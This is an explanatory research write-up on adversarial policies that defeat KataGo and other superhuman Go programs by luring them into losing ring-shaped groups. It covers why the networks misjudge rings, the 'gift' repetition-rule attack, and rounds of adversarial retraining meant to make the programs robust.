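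At move 74, the adversary starts using its "dead" stones. KataGo's group around them grows into a closed ring, which the adversary surrounds from the outside over more than a hundred moves.

Until move 189, KataGo can still save the ring and win by a huge margin. Pelrine says that someone who had played Go for only a few months could find the saving moves. KataGo doesn't play any of them, and after the adversary's move 189 it can no longer save the ring. The game lasts another 109 moves, and the adversary wins by 83.5 points.

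A group can be beyond saving well before it is captured, as a simplified example shows. Suppose KataGo's ring has six liberties and the adversary's white group inside it has four. The two groups share no liberties, and neither can escape or make two eyes. Whoever fills the other group's liberties first captures it. It is KataGo's turn, and it needs four moves while the adversary needs six, so KataGo is comfortably ahead.

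Suppose KataGo keeps playing elsewhere while the adversary fills one of the ring's liberties each turn. After two turns the count is four against four, and KataGo can still win the race because it moves next. After a third turn the ring has only three liberties, and KataGo is one move too slow. The ring is lost, but its capture is still six moves away, counting both players' moves.

### A confident estimate that collapses

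In a typical loss, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of the game. It then drops close to zero, often only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing KataGo's estimates with the final results. If $p$ is the probability that KataGo assigned to the result that actually happened, the error is

$$-\ln p$$

When KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 99%, the error is 0.01 if it wins and 4.6 if it loses. An estimate of 50% gives an error of 0.69 either way. In games that the adversary won, KataGo's error was high for most of the game and approached its normal self-play level only 40 to 50 moves before the end. By then the adversary has usually captured the ring, since games tend to continue long after the capture.

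In some games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning swings back and forth before the group is captured. FAR AI describes a game in which KataGo, with 4,096 visits, estimated its chance at 91% at move 248 and less than 1% at move 250. The estimate was above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, at 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the group on the next move.

These swings happened during a *ko* fight, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone but must play elsewhere before each recapture. Those moves elsewhere may have pushed the capture of the ring in and out of the search's reach, although nobody has tested this. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

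### Win rates against more search

Searching 32 positions per move was enough to protect KataGo against the passing attack. The ring attack still works at far higher settings. In all of these matches the adversary used only 600 visits:

| KataGo's search per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| None | original | 1,000 | 100% |
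| 4,096 visits | patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | original | 50 | 72% |

The patch had introduced a weakness in seki positions. This adversary trained only against patched versions of KataGo, but it does just as well against the original, so it isn't exploiting that weakness.

The last two figures are imprecise because each comes from 50 games. The 95% confidence intervals are about 69% to 91% at one million visits and about 58% to 84% at ten million. The drop between the two figures could be due to chance, but the adversary very probably wins more than half of its games at both settings.

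At ten million visits per move, KataGo split its search across 1,024 parallel threads so that the games would finish in a reasonable time. For a fixed number of visits, more threads tend to make a program weaker, so KataGo was probably slightly weaker than it would have been with fewer threads. It was still far stronger than any human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as many visits in its games against top professionals.

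The adversary does best with between 128 and 600 search visits. More search doesn't help it and may make it slightly worse.

The adversary's games rarely end close, because it either captures a huge group or gives up most of the board without gaining anything in return. FAR AI published eight sample games played at ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. The attack also needs a large board, since the adversary builds rings and wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

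### What more search repairs

KataGo loses to the adversary less often when it searches more, but not necessarily because it judges rings better. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo didn't search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also build fewer rings when it searches more. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms, who is less likely to eat a poisonous one but may be no better at recognizing it.

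To separate these explanations, an expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and picked out the last position in each from which it could still have won. The ring was already on the board, so KataGo could no longer avoid the problem by building something else. The researchers then checked which move KataGo preferred when it searched for longer:

| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
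|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An inconclusive move only postpones the decision, for example by making a threat the opponent has to answer. The sample is small, but search clearly helps KataGo escape many of these traps.

However, these games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained against victims with at most 256 visits, while the finished version had trained against victims with up to 131,072. To compare their traps, the researchers took 25 wins by each version and counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save its stones and the fastest possible capture, plus any delaying moves KataGo played. The average was 6.4 moves for the earlier version against KataGo with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 for the finished version against KataGo with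 ten million visits. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

If four moves are worth considering at every turn, searching eight moves ahead instead of six raises the number of possible sequences from 4,096 to 65,536. The search may also give few visits to the sequences that matter, because KataGo's networks evaluate the ring as safe.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the adversary learned to set traps that take more moves to close. That is probably right, but part of the difference may come from which games they counted. When KataGo searches ten million positions, it can escape many short traps, so those games aren't among the adversary's wins. The researchers consider this effect small because the adversary still won about three quarters of its games.

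The researchers' data are consistent with a larger effect. Six of the 25 games from the earlier adversary had a gap of only three moves, while every game at ten million visits had a gap of at least five. Excluding those six games would raise the earlier adversary's average from 6.4 to 7.4, which would remove half of the difference between it and the average at ten million visits. When the researchers gave KataGo 500,000 visits in those six positions, it found the winning move in five. In the sixth, one million visits weren't enough but 2.5 million were.

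The hardest test used five randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost with one million visits. The expert again found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still win, and the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is around a hundred times more than programs use in typical computer tournaments, so for now adding search alone can't fix this weakness. KataGo would play perfectly with unlimited search, but no computer could perform it.

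### How training arrived at rings

Wang and colleagues didn't design the adversary to build rings, and they didn't know about the weakness until the adversary found it during training. They later sampled games at intervals of about a tenth of the training run and asked an expert on the team to look for patterns.

The curriculum first matched the adversary against a small network from early in KataGo's training, playing without search. The adversary soon learned to beat it, but the expert could not make out a consistent strategy. The early network seemed to have trouble counting liberties in many kinds of position, and most of the traps worked only because it missed an imminent capture.

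After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was consistently beating the strongest KataGo network without search. It typically lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, then surrounded that group with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo could usually still escape until the last move, but it often made the final mistake of filling one of the group's last two liberties to keep two parts connected. The adversary then filled the other and captured the whole group. Only a minority of these groups were rings. When KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, it lost almost no games to the adversary at this stage.

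Meanwhile, the adversary began to lose more often to the early network it had beaten first. Wang and colleagues don't think this weak network had recognized the trap. When far ahead, it tended to make safe captures whether or not it needed them, as human beginners do. Some of those captures happened to save the large group. The stronger networks went for more points elsewhere and lost the group.

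From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly built rings. It struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps, and the researchers suspect that its traps were still closing too late. Successful attacks on KataGo with 4,096 visits seem to have needed a gap of at least three moves between KataGo's last chance to save its stones and their capture. Towards the end of the run, at 545 million steps, the gaps became longer and the adversary consistently beat KataGo even when it used much more search.

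This progression makes sense given the curriculum. Once the adversary faced the strongest network, it had to win 75% of its games before the next increase in KataGo's search. A trap that KataGo can detect with a short search eventually stops winning as the search increases, so training favours traps that take longer to close.

It was also expensive. The table shows how the adversary's win rate against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits rose with the computation spent:

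| Chip-days | Share of KataGo's training | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

If anything, the shares are too high, because the researchers' figure for KataGo's training is a minimum. Almost half of the adversary's training brought little improvement against this victim, and presumably served mostly to beat versions of KataGo that search more.

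The passing adversary had needed only 20 chip-days, less than a hundredth as much computation as the ring adversary. The ring adversary played about 11 times as many games, roughly one million, and each game took about ten times as much computation on average. Most of the extra computation per game went to KataGo's search, which covered thousands of positions for every move late in the curriculum. This is also why the ring adversary used 14% of KataGo's training computation but played less than 2% as many games.

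An attacker with a small budget couldn't have repeated this run. But the exploit only has to be found once, and people can learn it from the published games.

### How badly the adversary plays otherwise

Tony Wang, a Go novice and one of the paper's two lead authors, beat this adversary with both colours. According to FAR AI's *Human games*, he won by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. He had beaten the passing adversary by more than 250 points each time, so the ring adversary seems to play somewhat better Go, though its 17-kyu rank on the public server is still a beginner's.

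The adversary's losses to KataGo also show its limits. The team's expert examined ten games that the earlier version of the adversary lost to KataGo with 1,600 visits. In all ten, the adversary had got a ring onto the board, or a ring with one stone missing.

In four of the ten games, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it played elsewhere and KataGo rescued the group. In some cases the adversary wrongly predicted that KataGo would ignore the danger for another turn, and the recursive search found the right move. Other mistakes may have been due to the adversary's weakness at Go in general, or to its own misjudgment of rings.

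In the other six games, KataGo broke through the encirclement by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. It may have been responding to the threat, but most of its moves were also ordinary ways to finish a game it was winning easily.

### People learn the trick

Pelrine studied records of the adversary's games and then tried the strategy himself, without a computer's help during play. He is a strong amateur, ranked 6 dan, but KataGo would normally beat even the best professionals. Wang and colleagues describe his method roughly as follows:

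1. Place a small group where KataGo will surround it, and let KataGo's stones close into a ring.
2. Surround the ring from the outside.
3. Make the capture certain before KataGo sees the danger and defends.
4. Throughout the game, hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the result.

He played 15 games on the Go server KGS against JBXKata005, a customized KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest bot available there at the time. He won 14. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

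Pelrine then beat the same bot in handicap games, in which the weaker player begins with extra stones on the board. He gave the bot three, five and even nine stones. A human professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent. The large handicap made it slightly harder for Pelrine to set up the inside group, because the bot's stones surrounded that area from the start. By move 141 he had encircled the bot's ring, but with so many gaps that the bot could easily have saved the ring. Instead, the bot lost the group and resigned.

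A match from July 2026 shows how unusual Pelrine's results were. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. He *received* two handicap stones, and KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. He won the deciding game by contesting territory, with little fighting in the middle game. The two versions of KataGo aren't directly comparable, since the program had changed a lot in the meantime, but a 6-dan amateur would have no chance of matching Pelrine's results through ordinary play.

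Pelrine also beat KataGo when it used 100,000 visits and a newer network, which the team expected to be at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against. He beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits too, and won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits. Since the adversary had never trained against these programs, his wins suggest that he had learned a general strategy rather than a fixed sequence of moves. They don't show how well the trained adversary itself would play against other programs.

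Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* presented the 14 wins as a rare human victory since AlphaGo's win in 2016. The headline is right to mention the bot, since the strategy came from it. Pelrine needed skill to carry out the strategy, but there is no sign that he or anyone else would have found it without the bot. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness in that time.

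Other players worked out the trick from the published games. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a thread on a Go server's forum, one player summarized it as surrounding the ring from inside and outside, and said KataGo won't even try to defend. Another pointed out that the supposedly dead stones inside the ring have enough liberties to survive for a while, which puts the ring in danger. That player got a KataGo bot to abandon a large group but still lost the game because they were too far behind elsewhere.

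A third player in the thread posted a win against KataGo at 50 visits per move. That setting is below the superhuman range, so the win is weaker evidence than Pelrine's games, but the player had no connection to the research. Wang and colleagues report that other people have since used the strategy to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, and Sai.

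## Why Go networks misjudge ring-shaped groups

The ring trick works against Go programs that separate teams wrote and trained, so the cause is probably something they share. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all used convolutional neural networks, a design common in image recognition, and all learned by self-play. Researchers have tested both as possible causes.

### Counting liberties from stone to stone

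David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post from 2023. A convolutional network processes the board in layers. In each layer, it updates its numbers for a point using only that point and the eight points around it. Wu compares this to a game of telephone, because information moves across the board one step per layer. (KataGo's network also pools some information from the entire board, but a board-wide summary wouldn't by itself show which stones form a loop.)

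To judge whether a group is in danger, the network needs some idea of how many liberties the group has, and these can be far apart. Wu suggests that the network learns to pass running totals along the group. If stone $i$ touches $\ell_i$ liberties, it sends its neighbour $j$ the total

$$m_{i \to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k \to i}$$

where the sum covers the other stones of the group next to $i$. Leaving out $j$ stops a total from going straight back to the stone it came from. Each stone then estimates the group's liberties by adding its own to all the totals it receives.

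Passing liberty totals from stone to stone works for a group that branches like a tree, because every path ends and each liberty is counted once. A ring has no ends, so the totals keep circulating and the same liberties are added again each time around.

Here is an invented example. Twenty stones form the outline of a 6 by 6 square. The ring has four liberties, each touching a different stone. Consider the estimate at a stone that touches none of them. After 20 steps, the totals from both directions have gone all the way round, so the stone counts every liberty twice. Now replace some other stone that touches no liberties with an opposing stone. The ring becomes a chain with two ends, and the estimate is correct:

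| Steps | Estimate in the ring | Estimate in the broken ring | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

A network that counted like this would rate a ring as safe when the ring was about to lose a race to capture, as KataGo does. To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included. Wu points out that programmers often make the same mistake, writing code that works on trees but fails on loops because it doesn't record which nodes it has visited.

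Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, shouldn't cause errors, because a few network layers are enough to span the whole shape and such rings are very common in training games.

Wu hasn't found this rule inside KataGo. He said he was more than 70% confident that it was roughly right, or at least that the main reason was convolutional networks combined with too little data.

The post's author doubted that this was the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems involving groups with internal liberties. Wu replied that this supported his view, since KataGo fails only on large loops. He had also edited positions so that KataGo's stones still enclosed the inner group but no longer connected in a ring, and the misjudgment disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the group inside it.

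### Too few rings to learn from

A correct rule would take up more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, so training will favour it only if the simple rule causes enough mistakes. Wu guesses that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. Wu also thinks that what the network learns from ordinary races between large groups doesn't carry over well to rings.

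Early results from adding rings to KataGo's training support this. Its developers set a few tenths of a percent of self-play games to start from positions that already contained rings. Two months later, the network's predictions had changed greatly in many such positions and were still improving. If so small a share made that much difference, rings must have been much rarer before. Later attacks showed that the improvement was incomplete.

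In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the post's author took KataGo's failure as evidence against the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. Liberties are one of the few basic concepts in Go, and the author had been certain that any strong program would learn them properly. Wu replied that two simple concepts, the set of empty points next to a group and the running total that goes wrong on loops, fit the training data almost equally well. So few games distinguish them that a small difference in how easy they are to learn could decide which one the network learns.

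### Changing one stone

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside KataGo's network. They built pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones breaks the ring but does not affect the best moves or the fate of any group, so the evaluations should be almost the same. In both pairs where the ring was doomed, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

The researchers then compared the network's activations within each pair, without any tree search. Each layer they examined has 256 *channels*, which are grids with one number for every point on the board. In two channels at layer 26, which the researchers label M4 and K15, breaking the ring changed the values across the entire board. No earlier layer showed a comparable effect.

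| Position | Change | Status of the ring | Difference in the two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | swap the colours of two adjacent stones | doomed | strong |
| From a human's game against KataGo | change the colour of one stone | doomed | strong |
| Adapted from one of the adversary's games | move one stone by one point | safe | visible but weaker |
| Same game, with the ring already broken | change the latest move | no complete ring | nothing unusual |

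The last pair is a control. It shows that the two channels don't react like this to just any small change.

The researchers also compared nine versions of KataGo on one of the ring positions. The two newest, which had trained on rings, differed from the version under attack far more than the other six did. The differences were small in the early layers and became pronounced from about layer 21. At layer 26, the newest version differed most in the same two channels, so training on rings had changed a part of the network that also responds when a ring is broken.

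This tells us roughly where the error shows up, but not how it arises. Layer 26 comes after the layers where the versions start to diverge, and Wang and colleagues say that the two channels may not be the root cause. The channels also change at every point on the board, even far from the group, which would be odd for a liberty count. They may instead hold some overall judgment, such as who is winning, which would shift whenever the network's assessment of a large group changed. This is a guess, but it would also fit the weaker effect in the pair where the ring was safe.

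One could test Wu's hypothesis directly by finding the network's liberty count for a ring and checking whether it is too high. Wang and colleagues suggest layer 26 as a place to intervene, but they don't report trying to correct the two channels to see whether KataGo's judgment recovers. In the LessWrong discussion, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's policy network said one group had looked into a problem related to liberty counting but had made little progress.

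### Other programs make the same mistake

The adversary trained only against KataGo, but it occasionally beats other programs with no further training. Wang and colleagues report that it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few wins, the true rates could plausibly be from 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF OpenGo.

Both opponents were very strong. Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 positions per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. At these settings, both won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, about the level where KataGo becomes superhuman. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers worked out that a human who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank in the top 250. The researcher also confirmed that the adversary, which loses to novices, won by capturing rings.

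The adversary's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo don't show that these programs judge rings better than KataGo does. The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict their moves, so its predictions were often wrong. The two programs may also happen to prefer moves that make rings harder to set up.

Wu checked this more directly by giving ring positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent reproduction of AlphaZero. All three misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo. He expects an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo to beat it consistently. The researchers also cite a video in which two Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, seem to make the same mistake.

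These results make a quirk of KataGo's own training an unlikely cause, but they don't show whether convolutional networks or self-play are responsible, because the programs share both. One commenter argued that the two could work together. If a network can't easily represent rings in general, training against an attacker that builds rings in one corner might teach it to defend against rings only in that corner. The attacker would then move to another corner, and the network might forget the first defense while learning the next.

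### A Go program without convolutions

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes an experiment that replaced the convolutional layers between KataGo's inputs and output layers with a *vision transformer*, while keeping the rest of the network and the general training method. The transformer divides the board into squares of 2 by 2 points. In every layer, each square can use information from all the others, so information no longer has to travel step by step. Wu had said he had no idea whether a transformer would handle rings better.

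The new program learned only from its own self-play, so it couldn't have picked up the error from KataGo's games. Training began with a 4-layer network, moved to 8 and then 16 layers, and used 563 chip-days. The program is weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search. The researchers estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits and is slightly superhuman with 65,536.

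They also paid two professionals to play the transformer. According to the project's web page *Vision transformer*, it won two games out of three and lost the other after misplaying a notoriously difficult corner opening. KataGo once had trouble with the same opening, and its developers fixed that by adding positions from it to the training games. The transformer's training didn't include those positions. This is a second example of self-play leaving a gap that extra positions can help to fill.

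The transformer has the same weakness with rings. Without retraining, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 chip-days of training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. That is a lot of compute for an attack, nearly three quarters of what the victim's own training used. But Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits, and found this easier than beating the versions of KataGo that had trained on rings.

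The adversary also beat the transformer on a 13 by 13 board, which suggests that the problem isn't only that 16 layers are too few to follow a ring around a full-size board. On an 11 by 11 board, the researchers built a ring position that Black is winning. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White dropped to 1.7%, which is about right. With 2,048 visits, it judged the original position correctly too. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

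A small convolutional network trained in the same way also lost to the adversary that had trained against the transformer, so the attack doesn't depend on anything peculiar to transformers. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust. However, both networks became more vulnerable as they got stronger, so longer self-play alone seems unlikely to remove the weakness.

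The paper concludes that convolutional networks aren't the cause, but its experiment shows only that a Go program can have this weakness without them. That counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on information moving one point at a time. It doesn't rule out his broader idea, because a transformer could process the whole ring at once but might still learn to add up liberties from stone to stone if that is the easiest rule that works in nearly all of its games.

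The researchers name self-play and deep learning in general as the remaining possible causes. In self-play, the opponent has the same blind spot as the learner. It has little reason to attack a ring that both consider safe, so the learner rarely loses by misjudging one.

### Networks that learned from human games

An experiment with a different purpose helps to separate these two possible causes. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues tested whether mixing transformer blocks into a convolutional network would improve its play. To save computation on the full-size board, they trained their networks on a million games between strong human players instead of self-play games. One network had ten convolutional blocks, and the other had seven convolutional and three transformer blocks.

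The researchers took 24 of the published games between the adversary and KataGo, and started new games from positions where a ring was already on the board. Each network played 30 games against the adversary from each position. They also asked the networks to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and measured the average squared error:

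| Network | Games in which the attack succeeded | Error in predicted ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional only | 70.4% | 2.58 |
| Mixed | 23.9% | 1.07 |

The convolutional network had never trained by self-play and still lost most of these games, so self-play doesn't seem necessary for the weakness either. This evidence is weaker than that from the transformer experiment, because the games started with a ring already on the board and the networks didn't have to be led into building one. The networks were also fairly small, so they may have lost some games through ordinary bad play. But we would expect this result if the main problem is a shortage of examples, since large rings are rare in human games too.

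The mixed network did much better, so a network's design does seem to affect how badly it misjudges rings. But it was far from reliable. Its average error was about 1, which is what a network would get by predicting 0 for every point, favoring neither player as the owner. The convolutional network confidently predicted the wrong owner. Ju and colleagues tested only the existing adversary and didn't train a new one against the mixed network, so we don't know how much of the mixed network's advantage would remain against an adversary trained to beat it.

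Together, the experiments suggest that neither convolution nor self-play is a necessary cause. All of these networks, however, learned from games with very few large rings, through training that favours any rule that works in those games. This makes Wu's point about rare data the best-supported part of his explanation. That point doesn't explain why a network needs so many more examples than a person, who can learn to spot the danger from a few published games.

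### KataGo switches to transformers

KataGo now uses transformers. On 29 July 2026, its developers released version 1.17.0, the first official version to support them, and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. They uploaded the first transformers to KataGo's public training run on 25 August and began switching self-play to them. The run's highest-rated network is now a transformer, although the developers said in September that training problems were probably making the new networks weaker than they should be.

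The announcements don't mention rings, and there appears to be no published test of the new networks on ring positions, so it's unknown whether they have the weakness. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited interview, lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with, but that isn't a test of the transformers.

The earlier experiment gives some reason to expect KataGo's transformers to misjudge rings too, but they were trained differently. The first ones presumably learned mostly from games played by convolutional networks, since self-play switched to transformers only after they were uploaded. KataGo's training has also included ring positions since December 2022, while the experimental transformer's training did not. Testing the new networks on pairs of positions that differ by one stone would be an easy first check. Even if they passed,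 someone would have to train a new adversary against them to find out whether they can handle rings that the training positions don't cover.

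## Retraining KataGo against the attacks

Retraining an agent on attacks, or on positions taken from attacks, is usually called *adversarial training*. KataGo has trained on ring positions since December 2022, and researchers have trained new adversaries against several of the resulting convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues attacked a network from May 2023. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked two later networks and also tried a more intensive defence, in which attacker and defender take turns to train. Adversarial training has worked well for KataGo against adversaries the developers already had, but each time a newly trained adversary has beaten the retrained program.

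### Three standards for a robust Go program

Since perfect play is out of reach in full-size Go, Tseng and colleagues set three lower standards.

*Human robustness* means that the program doesn't lose through blunders a human would avoid. The researchers define this by imagining an observer who knows everything about the game and can ask a person with ordinary Go skills, and no hindsight, to choose some of the program's moves. The program fails if the person would consistently and intentionally get a much better result than the program gets alone. The observer decides when the person steps in, because otherwise the person would need to foresee the program's weaknesses or outplay it for the whole game. The better result must be intentional to exclude lucky escapes, such as when a beginner captures stones that are already dead and happens to save a ring.

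*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. If $C(\pi_\alpha)$ is the compute needed to train an adversary, the victim's robustness at level $p$ is

$$R_p(\pi_\nu) = \min_{\pi_\alpha} \left\{\, C(\pi_\alpha) : \pi_\alpha \text{ beats } \pi_\nu \text{ in at least a share } 1-p \text{ of games} \,\right\}$$

where the adversary may not use more compute per move than the victim. With $p = 0.1$, for example, this is the cost of an adversary that wins 90% of its games. Experiments can give only an upper limit, since someone may find a cheaper attack. With $p = 0.5$, the cost can't exceed that of training the victim itself, because a copy of the victim would win half of its games.

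*Inference-compute robustness* measures how well extra search during play makes up for a weakness. The researchers compare how fast the victim's win rate against the adversary rises as it searches more with its results against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. A victim does badly by this measure if it needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy.

### Self-play games that start from a ring

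David Wu picked the first training positions by hand from the adversary's games. He spent several hours adding versions in which the same group had a different number of liberties or different eyes. About 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then began from these positions. Go players online found other kinds of ring, the developers added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

The original ring adversary had won every game against KataGo when KataGo played without search. By May 2023, KataGo was winning 94.1% of these games, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website. When KataGo searched with 1,600 visits, it won all 400 games.

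Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 chip-days against the retrained networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% over 400 games at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40 games, or 17.5%, a very rough figure. It still captured rings, but in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Its win rate at 4,096 visits against its original KataGo opponent fell from 97% to 56%.

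Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on the strongest network from December 2023, which had received about 3.3 times as much adversarial training. They trained an adversary over several months, regularly switching its opponent to the newest KataGo network, and called it the *continuous adversary*. It won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the continuous adversary's games to the training data. That adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. The researchers then trained the adversary from 2023 against the May 2024 network for just 293 more chip-days. The resulting *big adversary*, which lures KataGo into building larger, oblong rings, won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

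Kellin Pelrine also beat the December 2023 network by hand with both styles of ring. He needed more than 20 attempts to copy the continuous adversary successfully, with KataGo at 512 visits, according to *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website. In the game he won, his last threat against the ring also threatened to cut off a valuable string of stones attached to it, so it looked like an ordinary move. KataGo gave up the string and then played elsewhere when it could still have saved the ring. He needed only three attempts to copy the big adversary, even though KataGo used 4,096 visits.

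### The gift attack

Most of the new adversaries started from one that already captured rings. To find a different weakness, Tseng and colleagues started another run from an early version of the original adversary, which could beat KataGo with search turned off but did not yet rely on capturing rings. After training against the December 2023 network, this adversary won by getting KataGo to give it two stones. It won 91% of games against that network at 512 visits, eight times the search the network needs to be superhuman.

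Here is a simplified version of the trick. Take three points in a row, with a KataGo stone on the middle one and the other two empty:

1. KataGo plays on the left point, which gains nothing.
2. The adversary plays on the right point and captures both stones.
3. KataGo would like to play on the middle point again and capture the adversary's single stone. That would leave one KataGo stone in the middle and nothing on either side, exactly as before the gift, and the rules forbid recreating an earlier position of the whole board.

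The adversary uses the delay to make a second eye, which brings a dead group back to life. KataGo could get around the ban by first making a threat elsewhere, because that would change the rest of the board. But the gift would be pointless even if the recapture were legal, because the board would be back where it started, with the adversary to move.

In one of the published games, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offers two stones at move 206, when doing so is still harmless. It makes the same mistake at move 344, which saves one of the adversary's groups, and again at move 366 on the other side of the board. The adversary wins by 10.5 points.

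KataGo had trained under this repetition rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. That input covers only the current position, so it doesn't directly show, before the gift, that the recapture will be forbidden. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the repetition rule. His best guess is that the network overgeneralizes. Similar shapes come up fairly often in normal games, but there the stones arrive in a different order and the recapture is legal. The exact form of the repetition rule almost never affects the best move, so a network that ignores it is right nearly all the time. Wu explains the ring mistake in a similar way, as a shortcut that works in almost every training game.

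The retraining on rings probably didn't cause the new weakness, because Wu found that older networks also misjudge the positions the gift adversary creates. The adversary can't beat the 2022 network even at 4 visits, but that seems to be because it has become very good at steering one particular network into those positions.

Search helps much more here than it does with rings, because KataGo only has to look two or three moves ahead. The gift adversary's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine beat KataGo with the trick when KataGo didn't search, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. He and his colleagues suspect that the trick works only if KataGo rates the gift highly enough to play it but doesn't search that area long enough to find the consequences, which is hard for a person to control. Adding positions from the attack to KataGo's training also worked. The gift adversary lost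 all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

The gift adversary's training also had a problem unrelated to KataGo's weaknesses. The adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until they reached a 900-move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. More than half of its games ended this way. The researchers first counted such games as losses, which reduced the share to 22%, and then penalized them more than the heaviest normal defeat, which eliminated them.

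### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues designed their second defence so that nobody would have to recognize dangerous positions. They began with the 2022 network and the original ring adversary, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo until its results against the latest adversary, which stays frozen, stop improving. KataGo plays 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself.
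2. Freeze the new version of KataGo and train the adversary further, until it wins most games at a chosen level of search or uses up the budget for the round.

In games against the adversary, KataGo learns only from its own moves, so these games supply about 10% of its training data. In preliminary tests, shares of at least 20% often made KataGo much weaker at normal Go, while shares of 5% or less slowed its progress against the attack. The finished defence lowered KataGo's rating by about 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits, but KataGo is still far stronger than any human.

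In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary when it used 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data still included games from all previous rounds. But it rarely won every game, and it still lost often when it used very little search.

The researchers kept the ninth adversary out of KataGo's training to use it as a test. This adversary won 59% of games against the final version of KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had trained against at most 512 visits.

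All nine adversaries captured rings, but they built them differently. The second put a very large group inside the ring. The fourth, fifth and sixth claimed territory and let KataGo invade it, which cut off the group that ended up inside. The seventh and eighth used inside groups with kos, and the ninth used a small diamond of four stones. A human who can defend against one adversary can defend against the others, because the defense is always to capture the inside group before losing the ring.

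### Two adversaries that start afresh

An outside attacker wouldn't normally have the eight earlier versions of the defended KataGo to practise on, so the researchers trained two more adversaries using only the final version.

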